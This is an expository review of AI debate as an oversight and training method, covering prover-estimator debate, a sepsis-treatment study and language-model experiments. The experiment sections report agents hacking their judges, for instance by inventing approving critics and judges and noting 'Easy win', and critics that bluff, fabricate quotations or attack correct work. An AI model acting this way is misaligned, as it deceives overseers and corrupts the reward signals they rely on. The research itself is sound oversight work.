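*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for the critic to test whether the advocate can answer the kind of question it claims to have answered. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two large primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the advocate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The critic knows the factors, so it can expose a false answer.

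For the login service, the critic could plant a fault that lets revoked users in to a copy of the code, then ask a fresh instance of the coding agent whether revoked users can get in. If the instance says they can't, the agent's confidence in the real pull request means little. If it says it doesn't know, the judge can ask why the agent was so sure about its own change.

The planted problem has to look just like the real one, or the agent could admit ignorance only when it recognises a test. For some problems the critic can't arrange this. The post gives the example of proof-of-work puzzles, where nobody can efficiently produce a random-looking puzzle together with its solution. Even when the critic can plant a problem, somebody has to show that it is about as hard as the original. According to a reply in the post's discussion, nobody had found a useful way to make that comparison precise.

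### Prover–estimator debate

A later protocol removes the need to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a pull request. In an ordinary recursive debate, one model writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

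That debate works because the reviewer knew where to look. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely, and ask for tests. Prover–estimator debate requires only this kind of judgment from the critic. The advocate becomes the prover and the critic becomes the estimator, whose whole job is to give probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

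1. The prover says whether the main claim is true.
2. The estimator gives the probability that it is true.
3. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims, and an agreed rule determines what their answers imply for the claim.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 3 and 4 are repeated for it.
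6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last claim directly.

The prover gets an opening reward if its answer matches a random draw made with the estimator's first probability. After that, it is rewarded for catching the estimator in an inconsistency. Let s be +1 if the prover called the estimator's probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In each round the prover earns a multiple of

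s × (what the subclaims now imply − the earlier probability)

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces what the subclaims imply. The multiples grow each round, so an estimator caught late loses more than it could have gained earlier. The payoffs are zero-sum between the prover and the estimator.

Suppose the main claim is that the cache keeps out revoked users. For each of three different sets of tests, the coding agent offers a subclaim that those tests demonstrate this. The agreed rule is that the main claim is true if at least two of the three subclaims are true. With one round of splitting, the multiples for this rule are 0.44 for the opening, 0.67 for the middle round and 1 for the judge's decision.

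First, suppose the main claim and all three subclaims are true. The prover says the main claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 40%. The prover calls this estimate too low and earns 0.44 × 0.4, or 0.18 on average, from the opening. If the estimator then admits that all three subclaims are true, they imply a probability of 100% for the main claim, and the prover earns 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 for the inconsistency. If the estimator instead stays consistent with 40%, the closest it can get to the truth is to give each subclaim a probability of 60%. The prover then picks any subclaim and calls its estimate too low, the judge finds the subclaim true, and the prover earns 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. Either way, the prover earns 0.58 in total. It would have earned only 0.44 if the estimator had said 100% from the start, so the estimator does best by being honest.

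Now suppose the main claim is false because two of its three subclaims are false, but neither model knows which two. The prover says the claim is true. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of one third. These numbers are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in the first two stages. It then has to choose a subclaim without knowing whether it is true. If the prover calls the estimate too low, it gains 2/3 a third of the time and loses 1/3 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. The estimator has defeated a false claim without knowing which subclaims were false.

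This depends heavily on what information the two models have. If the prover could identify the true subclaim and the estimator couldn't, the prover could choose that subclaim and earn 0.67, more than it gets for telling the truth to an honest estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by letting the estimator consult the prover's strategy and use somewhat more computation. In practice, the estimator would probably have to be a copy of the coding agent or a model at least as capable.

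### Stability

The honest prover did well because a wrong estimate of the main claim forced the estimator to be noticeably wrong about a subclaim. This is not true of every argument. Suppose the chance of being wrong about each subclaim is at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, for every value of ε and however the errors are related,

chance of reaching the wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × ε

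A low ρ means small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the main claim. When all three subclaims are true, a rule requiring at least two of them to hold has ρ = 1.5, while a rule requiring all three has ρ = 3.

For the case with 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. If exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, the estimate for each step is off by only 0.1%, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. An estimator can use this against an honest prover by giving a true claim a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent with each other. With the same multiples as before, the prover earns 0.001 for a flawless argument instead of at least 0.44.

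Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. Suppose two-thirds of the studies do. A sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong before the majority changed, and this gives ρ = 4 however many studies there are. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

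### What the protocol guarantees and what it rejects

Let d be the number of rounds of splitting. The main theorem has two parts. Completeness says that an honest prover earns, on average, at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does, provided that the argument is ρ-stable and the prover knows the answer to every subclaim. Soundness says that for any prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

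(share of correct answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where the estimator can make η smaller by using more computation. Soundness does not require stability, so using the protocol on unstable arguments costs usefulness rather than safety.

Using the payoff as a step reward requires some care. The protocol rewards true statements, so an agent that proposes a bad merge and admits it is bad could earn as much as one that proposes a good merge. The developer could allow the agent to claim only that its proposals are good. The soundness bound would then limit the agent's average reward according to the share of its proposals that are good.

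The rewards are also small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096 of the largest multiple. Training would still get a useful signal after roughly 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates, whereas choosing at random among ten subclaims in each round would find a single flaw only once in 100,000 debates. However, the estimator has to consider every combination of answers, so its work grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

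The protocol's main drawback is that it rejects some true claims. A prover loses if it can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, even when both models know the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. They also think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many uncertain human judgments.

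This rules out many security claims, since a single bad route into the service makes "no revoked user can get in" false. In effect, the protocol applies the cautious default of rejecting what nobody can resolve, except to arguments that can survive a few mistakes. That gives the coding agent a reason to look for a different argument or a different action. For example, it could add three safeguards, any one of which would keep revoked users out, and the case for the change would then have ρ = 1. If no such change exists, some of the claims might be suitable for formal proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

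*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lets the critic object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the advocate loses at once. If the critic doesn't object, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that it works out from the structure of the argument. For the drug studies, it would choose among those that the advocate calls favourable. If it is false that most of the studies are favourable, the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one that the advocate has misdescribed. If the advocate instead relied on 50 favourable studies out of 99, one mistake would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50.

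The same paper also proves that if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for it, one question at a time, no protocol can succeed with many fewer than ρᵈ questions. Under any such protocol, they would need at least 900 questions to be right at least 95% of the time about the 1,000-step case, whether the argument is sound or flawed.

### An attempt to train it

The soundness theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to train one. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure. For experiments, they advise updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-adapted opponent.

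Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular option was the right answer. The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

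Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates on each claim. The estimator learned every round from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's answer (0 is perfect, and a constant estimate of 50% scores 0.25). The prover learned every fifth round by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no upward trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of its distance from the original model stayed almost flat. Larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did no better. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant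 to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents converged on degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, but the results support a weaker conclusion. The prover hardly changed in training, so it did not learn to exploit anything, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not merely to model size. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the limitations, and any of these could explain the failure. The estimator also learned from labelled subclaims instead of from the protocol's own rewards.

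The experiment did not test obfuscation, because Guan and Hou did not construct any arguments with hidden flaws. It does suggest that the incentives have little effect until the models can divide a claim sensibly and give useful probabilities for the parts. Guan and Hou propose to train the estimator on a cleaned set of subclaims first, to restrict subclaims to fixed forms such as a quotation from the passage, and to introduce deliberately hidden flaws only once training is stable. Pull requests might be easier to start with than reading comprehension, since many subclaims could be tests that a computer can run.

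## A direct test on treatment decisions

Debate verdicts have worked better as a training signal in a much simpler setting. In their 2024 study, Sukovic and Radanovic held a debate about each treatment decision for patients with sepsis, in which a severe infection leads to organ failure, and used the verdict as a reward for that decision. Clinicians must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give these patients. It may take days to find out whether the patient survives, and even then it is hard to tell which decisions helped.

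### Patients, debaters and judge

The data came from 18,585 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Sukovic and Radanovic divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, 13 on average. At each step, the patient is described by 44 features, such as heart rate, urine output and age. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, including none, which makes 25 possible treatments.

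Two models other than the acting agent debate its choice of treatment. One argues for the agent's treatment, and the other argues for the treatment chosen by a baseline policy trained only on medical outcomes. They take turns revealing features of the patient's condition until the judge has seen six. Suppose the agent wants to raise the vasopressor dose and the baseline policy would leave it unchanged. One debater might reveal that the patient's blood pressure is low, and the other that urine output is normal. The judge is a small neural network that sees the two treatments and the six revealed values, and scores each treatment.

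The design follows Irving and colleagues' digit game, with patient features in place of pixels. (In a version of that game with four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.) In both experiments, the judge trained beforehand on randomly chosen evidence.

For the sepsis study, Sukovic and Radanovic paired the treatment each patient had received with one drawn at random from the other 24. Instead of asking clinicians to compare the two, they assumed that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's choice. The judge trained on these pairs picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time when it saw six random features of a new patient.

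### The reward for each treatment

The medical part of the reward, called the environment reward, is +15 at the last step if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. Smaller rewards along the way depend on lactate levels and a standard score for organ failure. The debate reward is +5 for a win, −5 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent receives a mixture of the two:

step reward = (1 − λ) × environment reward + λ × debate reward

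The debate coefficient λ ranges from 0, which gives the baseline policy, to 1, which trains the agent on debate alone. The agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of its step rewards, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

Because the two rewards have different scales, a moderate λ can give the judge a lot of influence. The total reward is 30(1 − λ) higher if a patient survives than if the patient dies, and 10λ higher if the agent wins a debate than if it loses. The table leaves out discounting and the smaller medical rewards. Its last column gives the share of decisions on which the trained agent and the baseline policy chose the same treatment.

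| λ | Gain from survival | Gain from one debate | Debates worth as much as survival | Same choice as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 35% |

At λ = 0.75, a single debate counts as much as the patient's survival. Even at 0.25, the agent departed from the baseline policy on about half of its decisions. Debate may not account for all of that difference, because treatment policies learned from these records can be unstable. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a simpler sepsis policy several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point for grouping similar patients. The later runs agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments.

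### What the debaters did for the judge

Sukovic and Radanovic measured how often the judge picked the clinician's treatment over the random one when different methods chose the evidence.

| How the evidence was chosen | Judge picks the clinician's treatment |
|---|---|
| At random | 65% |
| By SHAP, a standard way to rank how much each feature influenced a model's decision | about 70% |
| By a trained debater arguing for the clinician's treatment, unopposed | nearly 90% |
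| By a debater trained without an opponent, then attacked | 38% |
| By a debater trained against an opponent, then attacked | about 85% |

The study's best-known result, the rise from 65% to nearly 90%, comes from a setup without debate. One model chose all six features to support the clinician's treatment, and no model argued for the other one. Debaters trained with and without an opponent did about equally well at this. The result shows that a model told the right answer can persuade the judge of it. In real use, nobody would know which side should get all six turns.

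The debaters' results against an adversary are more informative. Sukovic and Radanovic froze each trained debater and trained a new model, called a confuser, specifically to beat it by convincing the judge that the random treatment was better. Each side revealed three features. The confuser lowered the judge's accuracy to 38%, worse than a coin toss, when it faced the debater that had trained alone, but accuracy stayed at about 85% when it faced debaters that had trained with an opponent. Each figure comes from 1,000 debates, so the sampling error is about three percentage points.

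The comparison has a flaw, because the debater trained alone had to reveal all three of its features before the confuser started, while the others took turns. But Sukovic and Radanovic also tested a solitary debater that took turns, and it did even worse. So the difference probably comes from training against an opponent, which teaches a debater to choose evidence that still looks good after a reply. For the login service, a model trained alone might cite only faster page loads, while one that had often lost over revoked sessions would learn to show that the cache handles them.

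The rise from 65% to 85% is therefore a better measure of the gain from debate than the rise to 90%. That comparison is also a fairly demanding test, since only the confuser could adapt to its opponent. A debate with four features gave similar results. The judge's accuracy was about 59% with random evidence and almost 90% with unopposed debaters, and training against an opponent again protected it from the confuser. Sukovic and Radanovic also tried rewarding debaters by the margin between the judge's two scores instead of by a plain win or loss, which made the debaters slightly easier to confuse.

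### Policies trained on the verdicts

When the trained agent and the baseline policy disagreed, the judge preferred the agent's treatment more often as λ rose. Sukovic and Radanovic report that adding the debate reward hardly reduced performance. They also found a trade-off between survival and the judge's approval, and in their slides they recommend a moderate weight on debate. The policy trained on debate alone remained competitive, although it never received a reward for keeping a patient alive.

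That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the judge had learned to prefer the treatments clinicians chose. The agent also learned from fixed records, which contain only treatments that clinicians gave. The method adds the debate reward to these recorded steps, so the debates that trained the agent compared the clinician's treatment with the baseline policy's. A policy trained this way should choose treatments similar to the clinicians', and it is measured against the survival of their patients.

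A reward that makes the agent's choices more like clinicians' could still be useful. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies trained on survival tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried. A judge trained on clinicians' choices would probably vote against that recommendation.

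However, learning from fixed records removes one of the main dangers of training on verdicts. The sepsis agent couldn't try an unusual treatment, see the judge accept it and then propose it more often. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the model that learned to impersonate its judge could experiment in this way. The sepsis agent could still learn the judge's errors about recorded treatments, but it couldn't search for new ones.

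Sukovic and Radanovic also trained a second judge that saw all 44 features, and trained policies on its preferences instead of on the debates. They then checked how often each policy assigned the clinician's treatment at least as high a value as the random one. The two kinds of policy did about equally well on this test, even though the judge in the debates saw only six features (13.6%). Their estimated survival was also similar, but policies trained with the full-information judge had an advantage that seemed to grow with λ. Six well-chosen features apparently contained most, but not all, of the information the judge needed.

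### How reliable the survival estimates are

Sukovic and Radanovic estimated survival from patient records, and no patient received a treatment because the agent recommended it. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose clinicians acted as the policy would have. If a policy always picks the same treatment in a given state, a patient normally counts only if the clinician's choice matched the policy's at every step.

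This can leave very few patients. The test set held about 2,788 people. Suppose a policy agrees with clinicians 70% of the time at each step, independently. Over 13 steps, the chance of complete agreement is

0.7¹³ ≈ 0.0097

or about 27 patients. Only slightly more than 6% of the patients in the study died, so one or two deaths among those 27 could decide how the policy looks.

Gottesman and colleagues tested several estimates of this kind on sepsis patients from the same database, comparing a learned policy with the clinicians' own policy, random doses and no treatment. The learned policy looked best under one method, but the medians were close and the variances large, and its apparent lead vanished under another. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that a "zero-drug" policy has also scored well in sepsis studies under the same methods that researchers use to justify learned policies. In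 *Position* (2024), Luo, Pan and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments and reported that random baselines sometimes beat reinforcement learning, depending on the evaluation method and the reward.

As a second kind of evidence, Sukovic and Radanovic report that, for every policy they trained, mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians had given close to the dose the policy recommended. But sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so even a poor policy that recommended small doses for everybody could show the same pattern.

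The claim that debate rewards barely reduce survival is therefore weakly supported. Sukovic and Radanovic measured the judge's accuracy directly against the recorded treatments, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

### An easier problem than a pull request

The random treatments in the preference data were often poor alternatives to the clinician's choice. At most eight of the 24 alternatives are within one dose level of that choice for both drugs, so at least two-thirds of the random treatments differ from it by two or more levels for at least one drug. When Sukovic and Radanovic trained a judge on neighbouring doses instead, its accuracy with random evidence fell. In the agent's training, the alternative was the baseline policy's choice, which is likely to be more sensible than a random treatment, so the accuracies of 85% and 90% may not hold for those closer decisions.

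A perfect score would mean only that the judge had identified what the clinician did. Clinicians make mistakes and disagree with one another, and Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that preferences from several people would vary more than their data did. They also warn that human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, especially when short of time. The confuser showed that their neural network also had weaknesses, though not necessarily the same ones.

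As in the digit game, the debaters could choose misleading evidence but couldn't make it up. They also saw 44 features while the judge saw six, which gave them a built-in advantage. In Elasky and colleagues' study of coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A rule that keeps evidence truthful can also exclude evidence that an honest debater needs. In the digit game, players could reveal only bright pixels, and successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rule was responsible, because an honest player could have ruled out an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. The sepsis debaters could reveal a patient's current blood pressure but not, for instance, how it had changed overnight. If debaters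 discussing the login service were limited to a similar fixed list of facts, they could raise the problem with the other three servers only if somebody had included it.

The format also ruled out obfuscated arguments, because a debate consisted of six numbers, with no chain of reasoning that could contain a hidden false step. There are only about 7 million ways to choose six features out of 44, so a computer could try them all on the judge. The confuser won by choosing facts that misled the judge, which is judge hacking, and a debater trained against an opponent could usually prevent it. The study therefore gives no evidence about what happens when neither side can find the flaw in an argument.

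### Later debates also counted

Each treatment had its own debate, but the training wasn't myopic. With γ = 0.99, a debate two days later counts about 89% as much as the present one. A treatment could therefore earn credit for making later debates easier to win, for instance by moving the patient's readings into a range where the judge reliably favours the agent's next choices. The policy trained on debate alone updated its estimates one step at a time, but each update included the estimated value of everything that followed.

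Sukovic and Radanovic capped that estimate at 20, roughly the value of four straight wins under the debate reward alone, so distant debates probably counted for less than they would have under the discount alone. Their results show that debate rewards can be combined with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not test γ = 0, so it remains unknown whether an agent trained only on the verdict for each action would plan well enough to treat a patient.

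### A debate reward for research ideas

*Debate as Reward* (2026) later applied a debate reward outside medicine, to train a language model to produce research ideas. The reward is 1 or 0 and comes from four model roles. A moderator runs the discussion, an analyst breaks down the methods in the idea and in a paper's abstract, a critic challenges the analyst's reasoning and looks for reward hacking, and an evaluator makes the final decision. This is closer to a review panel than to the sepsis debates, because none of the roles argues for a rival action.

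When the researchers removed the evaluator, every idea the group accepted was good, but it accepted only 3.3% of the good ideas. With a reward like that, bad ideas are rarely rewarded, but almost every good idea earns the same 0 as a bad one, so the model has very little to learn from.

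## Training language models on debate verdicts

Unlike the sepsis agent, a language model in ordinary reinforcement learning can try different ways to fool its judge. In 2026, several teams trained such models with a critic that argued against the models' answers.

### One answer as one action

In these experiments, the action is a written solution to a problem, and the verdict on it becomes the acting agent's reward. The task has no later steps that could contribute to this reward, so training is myopic without any special measures.

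The two settings are otherwise different, because no further steps come after a maths answer. The judge doesn't have to predict how the answer will affect the rest of a task, and the agent can't use one answer to make the next verdict easier to win. The experiments can therefore test whether debate reduces single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent, but not whether a verdict predicts what an action will be worth forty steps later.

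Maths problems also have known answers, which researchers can keep out of training and use afterwards to measure how far the judge has gone wrong. But maths is harder to debate than a merge in one respect. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to consider only whether the final answer was right, so even after the critic exposes a bad step, the answer may still be correct, and the judge has to solve the problem to find out. In a debate over a merge, the judge already has good reason to reject it once the critic shows that revoked users can get into the login service.

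### With and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained an agent of the same model class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the researchers kept half of them for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The agent began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

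Some runs used the judge's eight votes on the solution alone, and others let a critic reply before the judge voted. Another run rewarded the agent for matching the known answer, to show roughly how well it could do with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

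The critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. Two percentage points is a small gain from a handful of runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

The results after the peak matter more than the peak itself. Without a critic, the agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer would get the 72.6% by stopping training at the best moment, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. A company that trains its coding agent on verdicts about pull requests would not have those answers and could easily train for too long.

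To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a right solutions and rejects b, and accepts c wrong solutions and rejects d, then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The invented figures below, for 100 solutions of which 70 are right, show how either side can ruin a judge.

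| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Agent's average reward | Gap in acceptance rates | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agent hacks the judge | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Critic hacks the judge | 7 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

When the agent hacks the judge, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 80% to 71%, because most solutions are right and the judge accepts nearly everything. The MCC falls much more. In the actual runs, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

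### What the agent wrote

Without a critic, the agent learned tricks such as impersonating the judge or an opponent. In a late example, the problem concerned a boss who delivers nine numbered letters during the day, placing each on top of a pile, and a secretary who types the top letter whenever there is time. The task was to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 had been typed before lunch. The agent answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, since the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon.

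The agent then added a commentary in which an imaginary critic called Bob checked and approved each step. An imaginary judge agreed, and the agent noted "Easy win." The real judge repeated the mistaken assumption and accepted the answer. During such runs, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When the agent trained against a critic, this sort of commentary was absent late in training. The agent still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The critic's useful attacks pointed to steps the agent had skipped or claims it had not justified. In one debate, the agent had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and the critic explained in under 100 words that the agent's answer required a value the variables could not take. The judge checked this and agreed. The critic also complained about ambiguous wording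 in problems, which sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

The verdicts therefore depended heavily on the judge's own competence. In another debate, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it. A judge that couldn't do the algebra might have accepted the objection.

Kenton and colleagues matched versions of the agent against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic to see how long each kept learning. The agent improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. The researchers don't know why accuracy then levelled off below what training on the known answers could achieve, or exactly how the critic kept the judge reliable.

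When Kenton and colleagues had an agent without a critic set out its solutions in short numbered steps to make them easier to read, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Word limits and weaker judges

The debate runs succeeded only because the critic had to be brief. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess. The limits didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning. Their blog post reports that the agent's accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally won most of the debates.

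A word limit that works for mathematics may not work for pull requests. A critic might need more than 150 words to explain how a revocation on one server fails to reach the other three. A developer can tell that a limit is too loose if the critic wins nearly every debate, but will find it much harder to notice when a limit keeps out valid objections.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. A critic helped this judge, and a critic followed by a rebuttal from the agent helped it more. With the rebuttal, its accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critic alone. Rebuttals did not help the standard judge, probably because it was already reliable enough to recognize a bad critique.

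The weakened judge also led to worse behaviour. The critic invented quotations from the agent's solution and falsely accused it of misreading the problem. When the agent was allowed a rebuttal, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. The solutions and verdicts were still better with the rebuttal than without it, which Kenton and colleagues treat as tentative support for longer debates. A rebuttal might also help a judge without time to trace which servers a line of code affects, because the judge would see the agent's account as well as the critic's, though the agent's tone might be just as hostile there.

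### Instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, the prompt told the agent to produce a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the agent obeyed, often clumsily. On one problem it checked five cases, found that none of them worked, and gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. It sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong.

During training, the agent learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at a level similar to that of an agent with the normal prompt. This happened with and without a critic, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate. Without a critic, however, the standard judge again became less reliable as training went on.

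Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge often believed it, and training did not correct this. Even so, the agent's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates where the critic was not told to mislead.

They describe these prompts as a relatively mild test. The instruction applied to every problem, so training could weaken it on every problem. A model that misbehaves only in certain situations is harder to correct.

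### A critic that learned to bluff

Another experiment with a similar design had a less reassuring result. It used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, as both agent and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of a standard set of competition questions. In one version, the critic replied once to the agent's solution, and in another, the agent then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied again.

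Each training step used 512 debates, and a run of 100 steps cost roughly $250. The agent's solutions became more accurate in both versions. By the end, they were better than those of an agent that faced the Llama judge without a critic, but not as good as those of an agent trained on the known answers. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, all the methods did about equally well, because this judge could identify correct solutions almost perfectly at the start.

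The critic, meanwhile, learned to attack every solution, often by calling it incomplete and saying that it fell short of a proper proof. In the longer version, it also learned to agree in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then insist in its last turn, which the agent could not answer, that the solution was wrong. After about 50 steps of the longer version, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly.

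The researchers blame the critic's incentive to attack regardless of the truth and the fact that it has the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the agent can show that an attack is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. These two factors may also explain why extra turns helped in one experiment and not in the other. Kenton and colleagues' extra turn gave the agent the last word, whereas the two extra turns in the Qwen experiment gave the critic a second chance to attack.

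The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the agent without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most problems in an easier set of this kind, and they think this is why the other team capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to work within the cap.

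The same researchers also tried debates between two proposed solutions. The debaters often proposed essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued over trivial differences.

### What the critic's bluffing does to the agent's reward

The agent could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on the gap between how the judge rates right and wrong solutions, which can remain even when a critic makes the judge harsher towards both. The Qwen researchers similarly suggest that an agent has an incentive to write the best solution it can even when it will probably be rejected.

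This protection has limits. In the invented figures above, the critic's hacking shrinks the gap between right and wrong solutions from 0.52 to 0.07, as much as the agent's own hacking does. The Qwen experiment compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge casts one vote on each attempt and accepts only 8% of them, the chance that it rejects all eight is

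0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51

so about half of the problems would teach the agent nothing. The collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits shows that a bluffing critic can do real damage. The Qwen runs may have been too short, or their problems too easy, for this to happen.

Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic because, if the developer deploys only the agent's opening turn, no user reads the critic's false objections. But the objections still influence what the agent learns to write. If the critic wins by calling solutions incomplete, training rewards long, defensive ones. The coding agent might then learn to fill its pull requests with reassurances, or to avoid useful changes that are easy to attack.

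The deployed agent may also share its weights with the critic, as it did in both experiments. About half of its training there was practice at winning arguments by whatever means the judge allowed. Kenton and colleagues worry that an agent whose tricks go unpunished may come to believe that the ends justify the means, and they recommend debate mainly to prevent this. It is unknown whether practice as a bluffing critic has a similar effect, because neither team measured the agent's honesty outside its debates.

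If the company also uses debates to decide whether an action goes ahead, the critic's honesty directly affects those decisions. With the invented figures, the judge would block nine out of ten good merges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)*, which reviews both experiments, calls debate a promising training method but treats the exploitation of judges as unsolved.

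### Picking the best of many samples

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without changing any model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. For each problem, this took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate by answering yes or no, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

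To imitate training, the researchers calculated what would happen if each side drew several samples and kept the one with the best score. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that the best of n draws is the solution with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

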